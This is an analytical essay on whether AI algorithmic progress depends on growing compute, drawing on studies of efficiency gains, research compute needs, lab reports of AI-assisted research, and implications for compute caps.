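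A slowdown in compute growth would matter much less than a halt. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the pace at which the supply of AI chips is growing, effective compute would take between 3.6 and 4.3 years to rise a thousandfold, depending on the row. Forecasters who expect compute to keep growing at roughly that pace can mostly ignore scale dependence. Scale dependence becomes decisive if governments cap compute, if chip supply stalls, or if a forecast relies on software progress alone. FutureTech's 2020 warning that computing costs would soon constrain AI was premature, which is a reason not to assume that a halt is close.

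### Would algorithms really slow down too?

The argument that developers without more compute will make less algorithmic progress depends on two premises, that past gains came mostly from methods that save more compute at larger scale and that future gains will come from similar methods.

The evidence that most past algorithmic gains depended on scale is fairly good but easy to misread. Two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. Their total is 6.5 times smaller than the older estimate of 22,000-fold. Even if methods that help equally at every scale made up the whole difference, the share would still be about 72%.

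But a method can save more compute at larger scale and still save a lot at a fixed one. The researchers estimate that the Transformer was about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2017 levels of compute and 352 times as efficient at 2023 levels. On a logarithmic scale, roughly three-quarters of that gain was therefore available as soon as the Transformer existed, and the rest needed the later growth in compute. For the period as a whole, something like the "half" row in the table fits better than the 88% row, since Forethought's comparison of rising and fixed compute also implies that progress would have been about half as fast at fixed compute. In a decade without an invention like the Transformer, however, progress at fixed compute could be closer to the 88% row.

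This also means progress may come in jumps. Gundlach and colleagues describe long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare changes of design. Even if 2.8-fold a year is a fair average over a decade, it can be a bad forecast for any particular three years.

The claim about the future is weaker because it rests on only two past changes. The experiments also leave out the most important recent innovation, reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Nobody has measured how the estimated tenfold gain from this method changes with scale.

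Forethought's notes give a good reason to expect the benefit of reinforcement learning to grow with scale. The method reinforces successful attempts, so a model must already be fairly capable to produce any. Small models trained this way also stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Forethought acknowledges that this evidence is only suggestive. A clean test would be difficult because earlier stages of training also affect the result. The main benefit may also be improvement on unfamiliar problems, which has no agreed measure.

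DeepSeek-V3 is a partial test of what developers can do with limited compute, because US export controls restricted its Chinese developer's access to advanced chips. The model's final training run took 2.8 million GPU hours, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1 405B, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Scarce hardware did not prevent large gains in efficiency. But the methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale, and 2.8 million GPU hours is still a very large amount of compute.

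Even if scale-dependent methods dominate, Forethought points out that this could be a reason to expect faster progress, because each new level of compute may make previously useless methods worthwhile. If so, the modest past gains at fixed compute are a poor guide to what researchers will find at 10³² FLOPs. This is possible, but it mainly makes the forecast more uncertain and isn't evidence that the undiscovered methods exist.

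### How much compute do researchers need to find better methods?

Limits on compute could slow algorithms by making discoveries less useful or by making them harder to find. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, investigated the second possibility. The study lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. Some examples:

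| Innovation | Total compute (FLOPs) | Hardware speed (trillion FLOPs per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| A simpler formula for rescaling numbers (RMSNorm) | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| A faster way to calculate attention (FlashAttention) | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| Splitting a model's training across many chips (ZeRO) | negligible | 50,000 |

The Transformer, the most valuable invention in FutureTech's study, was also among those that took the least compute to develop. One chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second could repeat all the experiments in the Transformer paper in about 11 hours. Developing ZeRO took very little computation but a lot of hardware, so limiting total FLOPs would block different kinds of research than limiting the number of chips.

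Barnett then found that capping researchers at the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would capping them at eight H100s, NVIDIA's leading AI chip of 2023. The study concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

That conclusion is too confident because the published papers leave out failed experiments and much of the later work that confirmed a method in large models. The study also counts every innovation equally, although FutureTech's ablations suggest that most save little compute. These problems matter for innovations such as Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between model size and text, which corrected a mistake that was hard to see in small experiments. Training Chinchilla alone took about 6 × 10²³ FLOPs, a few hundred times as much as GPT-2. On the other hand, researchers under a compute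 cap would use compute more carefully and might look for methods that need less of it.

Algorithmic innovations are also taking more compute to develop. Among those that used a significant amount, total compute per innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical innovation will require 10²⁴ FLOPs and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s by 2028. A compute cap that would have allowed half of past innovations could block most future ones.

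So Barnett's results and FutureTech's are compatible. Researchers can probably still invent important methods with little compute, as they invented the Transformer. But without more compute, they can't recognize methods that look unremarkable in small runs, and they miss much of the benefit of the methods they do find.

### Research that relies on computers

The main argument for faster progress is that AI will increasingly do research itself. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022), an earlier FutureTech study, presents a more limited version of this argument, in which deep learning makes research more capital-intensive, meaning that a larger share of its costs goes to equipment. The number of scientists grows only about as fast as the population, but a richer economy can keep buying more computers for each of them.

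In their model, technology grows in the long run at this rate:

growth = n × (β + γ) / (1 − β − θ)

Here n is population growth. The exponents β, γ and θ measure how strongly new ideas depend on equipment, scientists and existing ideas. A larger β raises growth because new ideas make the economy richer, so it can buy more equipment to produce more ideas.

Equipment accounts for about 6% of US spending on academic science and engineering. With the paper's values of 0.4 for γ and 0.5 for θ, that share implies a β of about 0.026 and growth of 0.9% a year if the population grows by 1% a year. If the share were 30%, β would be 0.17 and growth would almost double to 1.7%.

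The researchers compared 136 computer vision models from 2012 to 2021 to find out how capital-intensive deep learning is. They measured how much each model improved on the standard results of its time and how much compute it used. They estimated each team's skill with a neural network trained on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict citations and journal quality from the authors' records. In the combined data, 1% more compute was associated with about 0.15% faster progress, and 1% more skill with about 0.28%. These estimates imply that a firm doing this kind of research would spend about a third of its budget on computing, roughly five times the share in US science and engineering.

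The paper estimates that if all US research became like this, productivity would grow 1.7 to 2 times as fast as its average over the past 70 years. It has since appeared in the journal *Research Policy*, according to Research Professional News' *MIT experts expect to see an increase in researcher productivity*.

That is a big assumption. Beating an image-recognition benchmark takes little besides computers and clever people, whereas a new drug has to go through trials. Many scientists in FutureTech's own survey said their main bottleneck had already moved to such later stages. The formula also gives a long-run rate that an economy might take decades to reach. And the model assumes that β and θ add up to less than 1, which rules out runaway growth.

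The study doesn't consider AI that replaces researchers, but we can use its estimates to ask how much that would help. Suppose training compute and compute for experiments stop growing, and AI has to speed up algorithmic research enough to keep effective compute growing 11.2-fold a year:

| Share of efficiency growth that depends on growing compute | Required speed-up in algorithmic research | Required increase in research labor |
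|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 times | 22 times |
| Half | 4.7 times | 260 times |
| 88% | 20 times | 44,000 times |

These illustrations are rough because the measure of skill has no natural unit, and an estimate from human teams that differed moderately in skill may not apply to hundreds of times as much labor. But they show why scale dependence matters so much for a "software-only" intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. A developer might be able to run the equivalent of 22 times its research staff, but running the equivalent of 44,000 times its staff would itself take a vast amount of computing.

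### What the laboratories report

By late 2026 AI was doing a good deal of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The log-odds of success rose at a rate of about 1.8 a year, more than four times the pace in FutureTech's survey of job tasks. The comparison is loose, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and may have begun choosing different ones.

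Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for running models. Some researchers used $23,000 worth of AI a day, so AI labor can be expensive.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant overall acceleration of AI research and development. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. Google attributed the new model's unusually high score to more compute and investment.

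The two reports conflict less than they seem to. If tasks of two to four hours make up half of a researcher's work, and agents do 46% of those tasks without taking any of the researcher's time, the researcher saves 23% of the working week and can do 1.3 times as much. The computer vision estimates imply that 1.3 times as much research labor, with the same compute, would speed up progress by only about 8%. Google might not notice such a small acceleration, especially if discoveries were also getting harder to make.

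Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account a month later. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build its successors) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if the lab now needs AI's help to keep up its earlier pace. But a company's leader has reasons to make its progress sound exciting, and the safety report is the more careful source.

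Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to criticize the forecasts of the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark give lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google found. The original AI 2027 scenario gives lengths more than 110 times as long. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than either forecast implied.

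The 33-fold gap in task length is a serious problem for anyone who reads benchmark results as a description of real research. The size of the gap is less informative, because task lengths exaggerate differences when success depends little on length. If the success-duration curve for OpenAI's tasks were as flat as FutureTech's, the gap would correspond to a success rate of 73% instead of 80%. If the curve were as steep as METR's, the rate would be 44%. At the pace FutureTech measured, the drop to 73% would set the forecast back by about a year, and the drop to 44% by several years.

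Neither company's report rules out a later acceleration. If OpenAI's agents kept improving at the same pace, they would complete about 84% of the two-to-four-hour tasks by October 2027. Under the same assumptions as before, that would save 42% of a researcher's time and speed up progress by about 16%. Larger effects would require AI to take over the longer work too, including deciding which experiments to run.

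### Limits on compute

One reading of the evidence is that a cap on the size of training runs would last longer than its advocates think. A draft international agreement from MIRI's researchers would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOPs. It would also restrict research on algorithms, because it assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year. According to Forethought, the draft describes restricting research as "controversial and normally a bad idea". At 3-fold a year, a run at the cap in five years would match a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOPs with today's methods, about half of what xAI used for Grok 4. If algorithms improved only 1.13-fold a year at fixed compute, it would match a run of 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, and there would be far less reason to restrict research.

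Barnett's results instead support the view that a cap leaves much of the research unaffected. The study also concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because those states already have enough chips for most experiments. Barnett therefore recommends combining caps with other measures, such as new laws.

How well a cap on compute would work depends on what a government wants to prevent. A strict cap would probably slow the development of models more capable than today's, because it would limit compute directly and reduce the gains from methods that depend on scale. It would do much less to stop developers from reproducing existing capabilities more cheaply. They can train small models on the output of large ones, and better post-training may help without a large training run. To restrict dangerous abilities that models already have, a government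 would have to lower the cap over time or control access to the models.

The reverse policy, letting compute grow while slowing algorithmic progress, looks harder. Forethought discusses one such proposal, AI 2040, which would increase training runs from 10²⁶ FLOPs now to 10³² in 2035. As training runs grow, scale-dependent improvements become more obvious. If nobody had invented the Transformer, even a badly built one would stand out today, because it might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one.

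Scale dependence also creates a risk when a cap ends. A method that cuts compute needs 3-fold in the largest permitted run might cut them 100-fold in a much bigger one. Developers would have collected such methods over the years the cap was in place, and could use them all at once when it was lifted.
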